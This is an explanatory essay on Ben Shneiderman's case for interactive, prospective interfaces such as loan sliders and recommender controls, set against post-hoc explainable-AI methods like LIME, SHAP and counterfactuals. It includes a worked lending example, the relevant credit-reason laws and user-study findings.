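# Ben Shneiderman on explainable AI and interfaces that let users explore outcomes in advance

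## Shneiderman's case for preventing confusion instead of explaining decisions

Ben Shneiderman is an American computer scientist and one of the founders of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design them to be usable. He founded the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland in 1983 and wrote a standard textbook, *Designing the User Interface*. Since about 2020 he has campaigned for what he calls human-centered AI, most fully in his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*.

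When a bank or parole board uses an algorithm and turns someone down, that person wants to know why, and many researchers work on explaining such decisions. Shneiderman thinks these explanations often come too late. He would rather give people an interface that shows them, before a decision, how different choices would change the outcome.

### Explanations after the fact

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Machine learning makes this difficult because a training procedure, rather than a person, sets the model's rules. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit past examples. An engineer can read every one of those numbers and still not know why one applicant scored lower than another.

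Shneiderman is referring to post-hoc, or retrospective, methods, in which a second procedure explains the model's decision after the model has made it. The explanation can be local (why the model reached its decision about one applicant) or global (how it treats applicants in general). LIME and SHAP are the best-known examples.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a model's output for a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case and runs each one through the model. Then it fits a much simpler formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this formula are the explanation. The formula approximates the model well near the original case but may not match it at all further away.

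SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Suppose a model prices used cars by age and mileage. Its average price is $10,000, and it prices one car at $5,000. The estimate for that car would be $8,000 based on age alone and $9,000 based on mileage alone. Age therefore lowers the estimate by $2,000 if it is considered first and by $4,000 if it is considered after mileage. SHAP averages the two amounts and attributes $3,000 of the reduction to age. The same calculation attributes $2,000 to mileage, so the shares add up to the full $5,000 difference. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order or, because the number of orders grows very fast, estimates that average.

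Researchers call both methods feature attributions because each assigns every input (a "feature") a share of the output. The result is a list of numbers, typically shown as a bar chart. Shneiderman studies interfaces, and whether a rejected applicant can do anything with the chart is a question about interfaces.

### From direct manipulation to human-centered AI

Shneiderman's position goes back to the early 1980s, when he gave the name direct manipulation to a style of design in which users act on visible objects through rapid, incremental and reversible actions, such as dragging a file into a trash can icon. The alternative at the time was to type a command and find out afterwards what it had done. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in the winter 2021 issue of Issues in Science and Technology, he recommends direct manipulation because it lets users "anticipate the consequences of their actions".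 He also recalls his public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on a user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and steer. The disagreement over explanations in some ways continues that debate, because an agent that acts on its own initiative leaves users with more to ask about than a tool they operate themselves.

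Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to AI. Engineers had long used a one-dimensional scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978, which runs from full human control to full computer autonomy. On that scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman admits that his own textbook had repeated this view. He replaces the scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that good design can often achieve high levels of both.

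One of his examples is pain relief after surgery. A plain morphine drip has little automation and gives the patient little control. An automatic dispenser adds only automation, while a trigger the patient can press, with a lockout to prevent overdoses, adds only control. He prefers a design that keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose the dose, while hospital staff monitor the devices from a control center.

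The same paper lists design rules that Shneiderman calls the Prometheus Principles. Three of them come largely from direct manipulation: a continuous visual display of whatever the user can act on; quick, incremental, reversible actions; and informative feedback after each action. Together they describe how a person can learn what a system does without an explanation. The display shows the current state, reversibility lets the user try things with little risk, and the feedback shows what each action did. Designs that follow such rules are, in his recurring phrase, "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable".

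The paper's best illustration is the phone camera. The screen shows the picture the user would get by pressing the button, and it changes smoothly as the user moves or zooms. Meanwhile, the camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. Hardly any users know how it does this, and they have little reason to ask, because they see the result before they take the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct the focus by touching the person's face on the screen.

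### How far he goes

Shneiderman kept explanation in his programme. His article *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020), in ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems, makes fifteen recommendations for software teams, their organizations and whole industries. His October 2020 outline, *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, lists the five for teams: audit trails, suitable engineering workflows, verification and validation testing, bias testing and "explainable user interfaces". The book covers the same practices in chapter 19, on reliable systems. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022), this is the book's longest chapter and puts an "interesting emphasis on sliders" that let users try out options and see how different weightings change a recommendation.

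Shneiderman's slides for a June 2021 talk, *Human-Centered AI*, show most plainly where prevention enters his argument. Under the fifth practice, he first lists retrospective explanations, both local and global. Below them he announces a "New Goal: Prevent confusion and surprise", which he proposes to reach through "interactive, visual, exploratory" interfaces that he calls prospective. He then shows a post-hoc report on a mortgage decision beside a prospective interface. His slides from February 2022, after the book came out, use the same wording in the same order.

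Shneiderman still supports post-hoc explanation, but he ranks it below preventing the need for it. In the 2021 essay, he calls support for explainable AI a "vital feature" of reliable systems because it lets people understand decisions and seek redress for those they think unfair. He then writes, "A still better approach is to prevent the need for explanations". Research Features, a magazine that summarizes academic work, presents his fifteen recommendations similarly. People rejected by a lender or employer need an explanation so that they can change their behaviour or challenge the decision, and European data protection law requires one. The pain-relief design he favours also includes explanations to help the patient understand why limits on the medicine matter.

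He also firmly believes that investigators should be able to look back at what an AI system did. The first of the five practices, audit trails, works like a flight data recorder. It lets analysts reconstruct failures and near misses, but he wants to spare ordinary users from having to do so.

### The argument and its examples

Shneiderman gave the fullest spoken version of the argument on the podcast Experiencing Data, while he was still writing the book. He said that people ask for explanations because a model's result has surprised them. The person affected says "What happened?", and only then does anyone turn to LIME or Shapley values. He had spent years looking for good user interfaces for these post-hoc explanations, and it took him a long time to find one. He argued that if the design instead walks people through a process so that they understand each step, can go back and can change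 things, they will not get confused or need to request an explanation.

Shneiderman's two models for preventing confusion are Amazon's checkout, which he describes as a seven-step process, and TurboTax, a program that leads Americans through their tax returns. Both are good designs, and TurboTax in particular makes a very complicated body of rules bearable. But it is unclear whether we can learn anything from them about machine-learned decisions.

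Less than he needs, I think most readers of the interview would conclude, and for two reasons. 

People wrote the rules that online checkouts and TurboTax follow. A checkout adds the price, shipping and tax, and TurboTax applies a tax code that anyone can look up. Users who get confused there have lost track of the procedure, and clear directions can fix that. With a learned model, users may not understand how the model turns their answers into a decision. An applicant can understand every question on a form, go back and correct each answer, and still have no idea what the result will be.

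The second reason is that Amazon's customer makes the choice and the checkout carries it out. Even when the steps are clear, a parole board or an employer is still deciding about somebody else, often based on facts that person can no longer change.

The phone camera is a better precedent than either, because its users preview the output of automation they do not understand. To get the same effect with a learned model, the interface has to rerun the model whenever the user changes an input and show the new result. The sliders in Shneiderman's talks are in effect what-if tools of this kind. The camera still has two advantages over a lending model, because anyone can judge a photograph by eye and a bad photograph does no harm.

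### Replies from explainable AI research

Other researchers share Shneiderman's complaint about interfaces. In *Human-XAI Interaction*, Chromik and Butz (2021) start their literature review from the premise that most XAI research deals with computing explanations and little with designing the interface around them, though one of the works they cite for this is Shneiderman's. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which the static displays of popular tools such as SHAP hindered even experts. Yet their search of human-computer interaction venues found 57 publications that presented some kind of explanation interface, so the shortage Shneiderman noticed was of interfaces that were good by his own standard. The neglect has lasted. *Explanation User Interfaces*, a 2025 systematic review, still describes a gap between the algorithms researchers design and their use in practice.

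Shneiderman's sharpest criticism on the podcast was of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and its XAI programme. He said that the eleven-project programme "has not really grappled with this in a good way", and added, "Show it to me." The programme's plan did provide for interfaces. Chromik and Butz say DARPA divided the work into an explainable model, which captures how the system behaves, and an explanation interface, which communicates that to the user. Shneiderman's criticism must then be that the teams neglected the interface. That may be right, and it would fit the pattern in the wider literature, but he offers it as an impression and does not go through the eleven projects.

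Even if Shneiderman is right about all of this, it does not follow that designers should try to make explanations unnecessary; they could try to make them better. Liao and Varshney (2021) take this approach in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*. They regard explainability as inherently human-centric, since an explanation that nobody understands has failed. They write that XAI has built up a large toolbox of algorithms and is now beginning to adopt human-centered approaches, with research on users and experience design gaining importance. On this view, Shneiderman describes the field correctly but concludes too much from its immaturity.

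Liao and Varshney's reply is stronger because XAI researchers already count Shneiderman's preferred alternative as a form of explanation. Chromik and Butz credit him with the distinction between explanatory interfaces, which convey a single explanation, and exploratory ones, which let users probe the model freely, but they classify both as explanation interfaces. Microsoft's design library does the same in its entry on NerdWallet, a personal finance company. The entry shows a rent-or-buy calculator in which users adjust prices, interest rates and the number of years, and presents it as an example of "what if?" explanations, under a guideline about making clear why a system behaved as it did. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, since a bank could offer the same slider before an application as a prospective interface or with a rejection as a post-hoc explanation.

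A more substantial objection to sliders is that they show users that changing an input changes the output, but not the reasoning in between. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021), a paper on a visual interface for algorithmic decisions, classes what-if tools as post-hoc explanations and finds them incomplete because they reveal the "if" but not the "why". Exploration is also slow when there are many inputs. Ten sliders with five settings each allow nearly ten million combinations, and a person will try perhaps a few dozen. However, each result the sliders show is the model's actual output, while LIME's simple formula only approximates the model.

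Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023) also address doubts about such approximations in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*. They object that applications in healthcare, education and advertising tend to rely on a single post-hoc explainer. If two explainers can give conflicting accounts of the same decision, a user who sees only one cannot tell whether to believe it. Swamy and colleagues would instead build models that are interpretable by design, so that the explanation comes from the model's own workings. Shneiderman agrees with them on the problem, but he would keep the model as it is and change the interface around it. His approach is easier to add to an existing system, but only theirs explains why the model made a decision.

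The premise that people ask for explanations because something has surprised them holds for many requests, but not all. Chromik and Butz list seven purposes that explanations can serve, and some have nothing to do with surprise. One is scrutability, which means letting users question the system and correct it. An applicant who correctly predicted a rejection may still want to know whether the grounds for it were lawful. Ron Baecker, another veteran of human-computer interaction, makes a related point in his 2022 review of the book. He praises the book warmly, but still considers explainable AI the most important problem that AI must solve if people are to trust it, and explainable user interfaces only a subset of that problem.

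In *Towards Explainable User Interfaces*, fellow interface designers Dix, Turchi and Wilson (2025) reply that good design does not make explanation unnecessary, with or without AI. They write that designers have had more than forty years of advice about predictability, visibility and feedback, yet the problems seem to be getting worse. They do not blame careless designers alone. Early theories of interaction assumed that the user gives a command and the system responds, but notifications and software agents now change things unprompted. Phones also show less of the system's state at once. Small differences in a gesture, such as how long a finger rests on the glass, produce very different results, so slips are easier to make.

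Dix and colleagues propose an interface that helps users answer "what just happened?" and "how can I do this again?". It might keep a readable history of the user's actions and the events they triggered, or let the user query any value on the screen to see where it came from. Where AI is involved, it would also show what triggered the AI and which information went into the result. Their short position paper has sketches but no user study, so it does not establish how often well-designed interfaces still confuse people. Much of what they propose, especially undo histories, would also suit Shneiderman, who has always wanted actions to be reversible. But their point about agents is hard to fit into his approach, because walking users through each step prevents confusion only if they are there for the steps. Users who come back to find that software has already acted can only ask what it did.

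## The mortgage applicant: a rejection notice compared with sliders

Shneiderman's standard example is a home loan. In his book's version, an applicant fills in three amounts: the mortgage requested, the household's monthly income, and its cash and other liquid assets. The applicant submits the form, the bank's model rejects the request, and a short text explains why. In the prospective interface, sliders for the same three amounts replace the form, and the applicant sees the result change while moving them.

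In an August 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, Shneiderman was milder than in his talks, calling interactive exploration of this kind "a useful complementary approach" to explaining why a bank or parole board said no. The mortgage is a much better example for him than parole, because a borrower can ask for a smaller loan but a prisoner cannot change the crime.

A post-hoc report can be more informative than a one-line rejection, and a fair comparison with sliders should use a good one. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) describes an IBM credit approval demonstration in which a bank customer called John wants to know why a neural network refused him a loan. IBM's software uses a contrastive method, which compares the refusal with the approval John wanted, looks for the facts that made the difference, and puts them into a ready-made text. The researchers extended the page so that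 John could click on terms in the text to read more about them. He can learn a good deal this way, but he still cannot change a figure and see whether the decision changes.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented lender, far simpler than any real one, scores applications with this formula, in which all amounts are in thousands of dollars:

Score = 0.4 × monthly income + 0.02 × liquid assets − 0.01 × loan − 0.5

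The lender approves any application that scores zero or above. The applicant earns $5,000 a month, has $20,000 in liquid assets and wants to borrow $250,000. The score is 2 + 0.4 − 2.5 − 0.5, or −0.6, so the lender rejects the application. The average applicant, who earns $6,000 a month, has $40,000 in liquid assets and wants to borrow $240,000, scores 0.3.

A SHAP explanation divides the 0.9 gap between these two scores among the three inputs. The formula only adds and subtracts, so the order of the inputs makes no difference. Each input's share is its weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average for that input.

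| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Share of the gap | Change that reaches zero by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $5,000 | $6,000 | −0.4 | $1,500 more |
| Liquid assets | $20,000 | $40,000 | −0.4 | $30,000 more |
| Loan | $250,000 | $240,000 | −0.1 | $60,000 less |

The loan may be easier to change than income or savings, although anyone who saw only the shares would conclude that income and savings caused the rejection and that the loan hardly mattered. Few people can get a 30 percent raise or more than double their savings by next month, but a buyer willing to look at cheaper houses can borrow $60,000 less. Sliders would also help the applicant find combinations that reach zero, such as borrowing $30,000 less and having $15,000 more in assets.

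The shares correctly explain why this applicant scored below the average one. The two loans are nearly the same size, so cutting this one to the average would gain only 0.1, but the applicant could cut it further. A feature attribution doesn't show how far an input could change or what the change would require of the applicant, and someone deciding what to do next needs to know both.

### Counterfactual explanations

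The counterfactual explanation, a method in explainable AI, comes much closer to the sliders. It gives a change in the inputs that would have led to a different decision, such as "You would have got this loan if you had asked for $190,000." Researchers call the steps a person can take to turn a refusal into an approval "algorithmic recourse," and they usually use counterfactuals to find them.

Sliders and counterfactual explanations both show what the same model would return if the inputs were different. With a slider, the applicant chooses the inputs, whereas counterfactual software searches for inputs that would lead to approval, normally preferring the smallest change. Applicants usually use sliders before applying and receive counterfactuals after a rejection, but a bank could just as well offer counterfactuals to people who have not yet applied.

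It matters who chooses the question, because "the smallest change" can be measured in different ways. If the invented lender's software measures change in dollars, the smallest is $1,500 of monthly income, and it will advise the applicant to get a raise. If it measures change in percentages, the smallest is the change to the loan, at 24 percent, compared with 30 percent for income and 150 percent for assets. Neither measure takes account of whether the applicant has just been promoted or has a rich relative. The applicant knows such things and, with sliders, can act on them without telling the bank.

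The price is that the applicant has to do the searching, which is slow when there are many inputs.

*Designing an Interactive Interface for FACET* (Dion, Genin and colleagues, 2024) describes a loan application screen built by students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. FACET is a program that finds counterfactuals for models made of many decision trees. It returns ranges, whereas most such programs return a single point. For the invented lender, it could return an income of at least $5,000, assets of at least $35,000 and a loan of at most $220,000, since every application within those limits passes. The user can narrow the range for any input or lock it, so that FACET searches only among the changes the user would consider. The user can also rank the inputs by preference and save a result to look at later.

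Ranges also help with a weakness that sliders and single counterfactuals share. An applicant who aims for a score of exactly zero will fail if the bank values the assets slightly lower or retrains its model in the meantime. A range at least shows how much margin the applicant has, but it does not commit the bank to anything. If a slider showed an approval that the bank later withheld, it would cause the surprise that Shneiderman wants to prevent.

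### Existing what-if tools

The best-known tool of this type was built for developers. Google's What-If Tool began as a way to edit one case and rerun a model's prediction without writing code. Its intended users had been writing awkward programs to do this for each model. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes how the team expanded it over 15 months to support testing hypothetical cases, making sense of a dataset, and checking a model's performance and fairness. Counterfactuals were new to many of these users, and the team had to add a lot of documentation to the tool. A bank should expect its customers to need at least as much help.

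The Google team also reduced one form of direct manipulation after hearing from users. In an early version, moving the threshold for a positive prediction immediately rearranged the data points on the screen. Designers usually consider such tight links good practice, and Shneiderman's own rules include giving quick feedback after every action. The display had many data points, so the case does not count against three sliders and a score, but it does suggest that instant feedback can be too much on a crowded display.

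The NerdWallet rent-or-buy calculator in Microsoft's design library is closer to what Shneiderman has in mind, since it is for ordinary people making a housing decision. But it doesn't involve a lender's decision. Users can estimate interest rates and get a useful answer, and nobody has a reason to cheat or to keep the formula secret. The hypothetical lender's sliders would be harder to offer because they reveal how the lender will judge the user.

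So none of these three tools shows that lending sliders work for borrowers. The FACET students tested whether their software ran correctly on different datasets and left user testing for later.

### Gaming, causes and facts that cannot change

A lender may worry that people will use sliders to learn how to game the model. Our applicant could borrow $30,000 from a brother, show the bank the balance, get the mortgage and then repay the brother. The score would rise to zero, but the loan would be as risky as before.

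Whether sliders help applicants game the model depends on the input. An applicant who tries the slider and then asks for a smaller loan has not gamed anything, because a smaller loan is safer for the bank. Income and assets are easier to exaggerate, but mortgage lenders already check payslips and bank statements, and they can ask where a sudden deposit came from. If an input is easy to fake and hard to check, the lender's model has a problem with or without sliders.

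Sliders reveal more about a lender's model than a notice does. If the invented lender displayed its exact score, anyone could work out the whole formula from four well-chosen settings, because it has only three weights and a constant. Showing only "approved" or "refused", or limiting the number of tries, would slow this down but make the tool less helpful to honest users. A real model would take far longer to copy. In *Why Ben Shneiderman is Writing a Book*, his interview with O'Neill (2021), Shneiderman called explainability "a competitive advantage" because people prefer systems they understand. Many lenders will probably decide that this advantage does not outweigh the loss of secrecy.

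The objection about causes is more serious because it affects honest applicants. A slider changes one input and holds the others still, but in practice changing one input often changes others. Suppose our applicant puts all $20,000 of savings into the down payment and borrows $230,000. Moving only the loan slider shows an improvement from −0.6 to −0.4. But spending the savings lowers the score by 0.4, so the true score is −0.8, which is further from approval than before. Buying a house that costs $20,000 less would have produced the −0.4 shown, so the same slider movement can represent two actions with opposite results.

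*Outcome-Explorer* addresses this problem with a what-if interface built on a causal model, a diagram of which inputs affect which others, so that changing one input also updates everything that depends on it. The researchers imagine a bank adviser going through the options with a client, or a bank putting the interface on its website with a short instructional video. The interface works only as well as the diagram, which somebody has to draw. Savings and down payments involve simple arithmetic, but the bank would be guessing at how, for example, a change of job would affect income and debt over the next few years. The researchers also leave open how complex such a model can get before people without training stop understanding it, and their participants were all between 19 and 35.

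For most mortgages, a simpler fix would probably be enough. The bank could ask where the money for a smaller loan is coming from and adjust the assets slider to match.

Other inputs cannot change at all, such as a past default or the applicant's age. A slider for age would be useless as advice and rather insulting. FACET's locks keep such inputs out of the search. But if every input that matters is locked, the interface can only show that there is no way to be approved, and the applicant will still want an explanation.

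Letting users change facts that are fixed in real life can also help them check a model for fairness. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) includes a panel for predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Users judging the defendant can change race from a drop-down list, sex with buttons, and age and number of prior crimes with sliders, and see whether the prediction changes. The defendant cannot act on the result, but a prediction that changes with race alone matters to anyone who cares about fairness. A bank's interface could therefore lock these inputs for applicants who are planning and unlock them for auditors. The audit would still miss discrimination through other inputs, such as an address that closely tracks race.

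### Reasons for someone already refused

If the applicant earns $6,500 a month and the sliders show a score of exactly zero, the bank may still refuse the application because a clerk entered $5,000. The sliders worked correctly, but they don't help here. The applicant now needs a record of the data the bank used in this decision, which is a simple post-hoc explanation. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes redress for algorithmic harms as one of the most important purposes of explanations. Shneiderman also accepts this purpose, and prevention cannot replace it.

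US and EU law both give refused borrowers some right to reasons. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. In the notice, the lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants they have a right to ask for them. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

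These notices have the fault shown in the worked example. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may choose its reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. For the invented lender, this method corresponds to the column of shares in the table, so the notice would name income and assets and could leave out the loan. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant could receive a lawful notice and never learn that borrowing $60,000 less would have been enough.

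European law has moved closer to counterfactuals. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such customers to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A copy of the algorithm is not enough, since hardly anyone could understand it. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it should enable the person to contest the decision. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

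The Court also said that the national court could find an explanation sufficiently intelligible if it told the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is effectively a counterfactual explanation. The Court offered it as one acceptable way to explain a credit profile and did not require it of every lender. A bank would have a decent argument that it had complied if it sent its sliders with the refusal, set to the data it had used, but not if it had offered them only beforehand, because the right concerns the decision it actually made.

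Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers significant adverse decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 falls under the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this type to December 2, 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, refused borrowers may get little from it before then. In the meantime, the data protection ruling matters more to them.

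Sliders could accidentally weaken these rights. Someone who sees "refused" on a bank's website and gives up may not count as having applied, and so may never receive a notice or have a decision to contest. The commentary on Regulation B partly addresses this by treating an inquiry as an application once the lender has evaluated the person's information and declined. It is unclear whether using sliders would meet that test. A bank could resolve this by adding a button beside the sliders that lets the user apply anyway and get the reasons in writing.

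## Recommender systems: letting users adjust what the algorithm weighs

A recommender system picks books, films, songs or posts for a user, usually by predicting from past behaviour what that user will like. Sliders suit these systems better than they suit mortgage decisions. A mortgage applicant who moves an income slider is testing a fact that the lender will later check against payslips, whereas a reader who asks for a more optimistic book is stating a wish that nobody has a reason to fake. If the book is dreary, the reader has lost an evening at most and can move the slider again. The reader also judges the result, as the phone user does with a photograph.

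In the October 2021 version of his talk *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman followed the mortgage sliders with two slides on recommenders. One is about Whichbook, a free website for finding books, and the other is titled "Recommender Control Panels".

### Whichbook and its human raters

On Whichbook, users move sliders for moods and other qualities, and the site offers matching books. It suggests trying "unpredictable", "optimistic" and lots of sex together, then swapping "optimistic" for "unusual" to see how much the books change. Clicking on a cover shows a short comment on what the book is like to read, a sample paragraph and a few similar works. The site deliberately omits genre search so that a request can turn up books from genres the user normally avoids. In a few minutes, users learn what each slider does and perhaps something about their own taste. But they cannot enter their own mood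 ratings, so a reader who finds an "optimistic" book miserable cannot correct the score.

Whichbook probably uses no machine learning. Its makers, who developed it with libraries in 2000, advertise it as "Rated by readers, not robots" in Opening the Book's *Audience Development*. People read the books and score them, and according to *These sites and apps will help you assemble the perfect holiday reading list*, new raters get guidance on matching their scores to the site's standard. Software still has to compare users' slider settings with the scores, but simple arithmetic would be enough.

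Whichbook is a weaker example because, like TurboTax, it has no learned model to explain. Its sliders and ratings use the same words, so a book comes up under "optimistic" because a person found it optimistic. A learned recommender often describes each book by a long list of numbers, learned because they help predict clicks or purchases. Those numbers have no names, so a designer must first decide what each slider should control. Whichbook avoids this problem by having people read the books, which would be impractical for a social network with millions of new posts a day.

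### Two ways to attach a slider

One solution is to give users sliders for the recommender's inputs. *TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) does this for music. The left column of the screen lists bands the user has liked on Facebook, each with a slider that starts in the middle. The center column shows items connected with those bands: Wikipedia articles and categories, Facebook friends with similar taste, and Twitter users who know about the bands. The right column shows the recommended bands, with lines linking them to the items that produced them. If the user drags Pink Floyd's slider up, the category "English Rock Music Groups" rises too, and so do the Beatles, Radiohead and Oasis, while the slider is still moving. Each of the three sources also has its own slider, so a user who doubts their friends' taste can give Facebook less weight.

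Another solution is to leave the learned model alone and add a part with names to the final score. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a political news recommender with two sliders for each of eleven topics, such as abortion or taxes. One slider sets how much the user wants to read about the topic, and the other sets the political stance of the articles. The software scores each article like this:

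Score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the user's profile

The prediction comes from a model that learns from the words in articles the user has voted up or down. The match is the average of two numbers, one for topic and one for stance. An article with a 90 percent chance of an up-vote but a match of 0.3 scores 0.54, so it ranks below an article with a 50 percent chance and a match of 0.7, which scores 0.62. The user can therefore overrule the model's prediction without understanding how the model works.

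These news sliders display the average stance and the mix of topics among the 200 top-ranked articles. When the user drags one, the software tries different profiles until it finds one that gives the requested result. The bank's sliders work in the opposite direction, because the user sets the inputs and the program calculates the outcome. Counterfactual software for a refused loan also starts from the desired outcome and searches for inputs that produce it.

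### What users gained

Bostandjiev and colleagues tested TasteWeights on 32 people, mostly students, who adjusted the system and then rated 15 recommendations from each of nine methods. The full interface scored 7.5 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, while the best automatic method scored about 6. Participants also agreed that the system helped them understand how they got their recommendations. The researchers call the comparison of scores unfair because people using the full interface watched the list change and could keep adjusting until they liked it, which is the benefit Shneiderman expects from a preview.

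Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012), in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, used a modified TasteWeights to separate the effect of adjusting the system from the effect of seeing how it works. Their 267 participants first adjusted the weights of either their bands or their friends, or skipped this stage. They then saw either a bare list of recommendations or the full graph with its connecting lines. Adjusting the weights and seeing the graph each made the system easier to understand. People who understood the system better tended to feel more in control, and those who felt more in control tended to think more highly of the recommendations and be more satisfied with the system. The star ratings that people gave the recommended bands differed much less, averaging 3.4 out of five for people who had adjusted their friends' weights, 3.3 for those who had adjusted nothing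 and 3.1 for those who had adjusted their bands' weights.

The result is awkward for Shneiderman because the graph is a kind of explanation, and it helped people whether or not they had control. If control made explanations unnecessary, the graph should have added little for people who had already set the weights. But adjusting and inspecting were separate stages, so the experiment did not test control with a preview, where users see the recommendations change as they move a slider.

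Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether controls work. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites an experiment in which people reported higher satisfaction with a system whose controls had random effects. A convincing study has to measure both what the controls did and how people felt about them.

Liu and colleagues tested sliders for adjusting news recommendations with 102 American voters. They recruited the participants in late 2021, though the paper has a 2024 copyright date and was posted online in 2026. Half the participants had sliders, and half had only up-votes and down-votes. Each person voted on 30 articles, which took about an hour. The researchers measured how extreme the recommended news was on a scale from 0 (center) to 2 (far left or far right). Among people who started with moderately or very extreme news, those with sliders lowered the average by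 about 0.4, while those without barely changed it. People who started with the mildest news tended to use the sliders to get more extreme news. Both results suggest that the sliders gave users more of what they wanted, whether or not it was good for them.

Users with sliders said they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less. The researchers suggest that the slider panel took too much mental effort or led people to articles they disagreed with.

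The sliders also could not show users how diverse their recommendations were. A stance slider shows an average, so its middle position can mean centrist articles or an even mix of left and right. The range of political views in the recommendations narrowed by about the same amount in both groups, yet people in both groups agreed that they had seen diverse perspectives. After the session, the researchers showed the group without sliders a simple chart of the articles they had been given, and far fewer still thought the selection was diverse.

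Newer work is more encouraging about effort. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built controls for feeds on the social network Bluesky and had ten people compare three versions, each adding to the one before. The richer versions did not necessarily feel like more work. It mattered more whether people could check what a control had done and fix a bad result, which is close to Shneiderman's rules about feedback and reversible actions. The sample was small, though, and the participants had agreed to try the controls.

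### Whether people use the controls

Most people do not use such controls. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) gathers experience from inside the platforms, most of which report that fewer than 10% of users actively use ranking controls other than following accounts. Some platforms have tried introducing the controls to new users, prompting people to use them or placing them on every item. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* adds that many users do not know the controls exist or what they do.

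Studies can hide this problem. Participants in *Beyond Centralization* (2026) made 248 changes to the settings of an experimental recommender, but they were there to try it out. Liu and colleagues sent users to the slider panel after every five articles, and again after three down-votes in a row, so it is hard to tell from their results who would have opened it unprompted.

Low stakes probably explain part of the neglect. Someone who loses little from a bad recommendation has little reason to spend ten minutes preventing the next one, while a mortgage applicant has far more reason to explore. Another cause is harder to fix through design. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that controls depend on users knowing what to adjust, when often they only feel that something is off. These users can still recognize a bad recommendation and ask why it appeared. Unless far more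 people open the panels, a platform that wants users to understand it will also need short explanations beside the items.

Borrowing someone else's settings may be more realistic than expecting everyone to make their own. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of custom feeds are now publicly available, some with tens of thousands of users. Whichbook offers ready-made settings such as "feelgood" for people who don't want to move the sliders.

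### When the inputs have no names

The news panel already has 22 sliders for eleven topics, but users still cannot ask for liberal articles on abortion and a mix of views on taxes. Liu and colleagues considered adding this option but worried that it would overwhelm people. Many other preferences have no obvious slider. One film fan, for example, knew the "vibe" they wanted but could not translate it into a genre.

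That person was taking part in a study reported in *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), which describes a recommender system that accepts requests in ordinary language. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) first rates how well many films fit many sample requests. A faster model then learns to predict those ratings, and the recommender combines its output with the usual prediction of what the user will like. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus a text box.

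On seven-point scales, participants rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with the text box and 3.2 without it. Their sense of control rose from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7, with no significant increase in effort. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15 percent to 5 percent. The participants were a small group of film enthusiasts, who may be unusually good at describing what they want to watch.

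A text box lacks some of what makes sliders easy to learn. A slider shows its whole range and current position, and the user can nudge it and watch what happens. With text, the user has to guess which words will work and has no obvious way to ask for a "vibe" one notch stronger. The user keeps only two features of direct manipulation, seeing the result quickly and being able to try again.

Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist (2024), in *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools*, see a more general gap in Shneiderman's programme. They write that he and others have pointed to many good tools, but that there is "no clear definition or generative mechanism" for building more. A designer who admires the phone camera therefore still has no method for designing a good interface for a different task. The criticism is friendly, since they adopt his Prometheus Principles and try to supply what is missing. They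 define human-centered AI tools as interactive software that uses an AI model to extend people's abilities while addressing concerns such as fairness and privacy. Whichbook probably has no AI model, so it would fall outside this definition.

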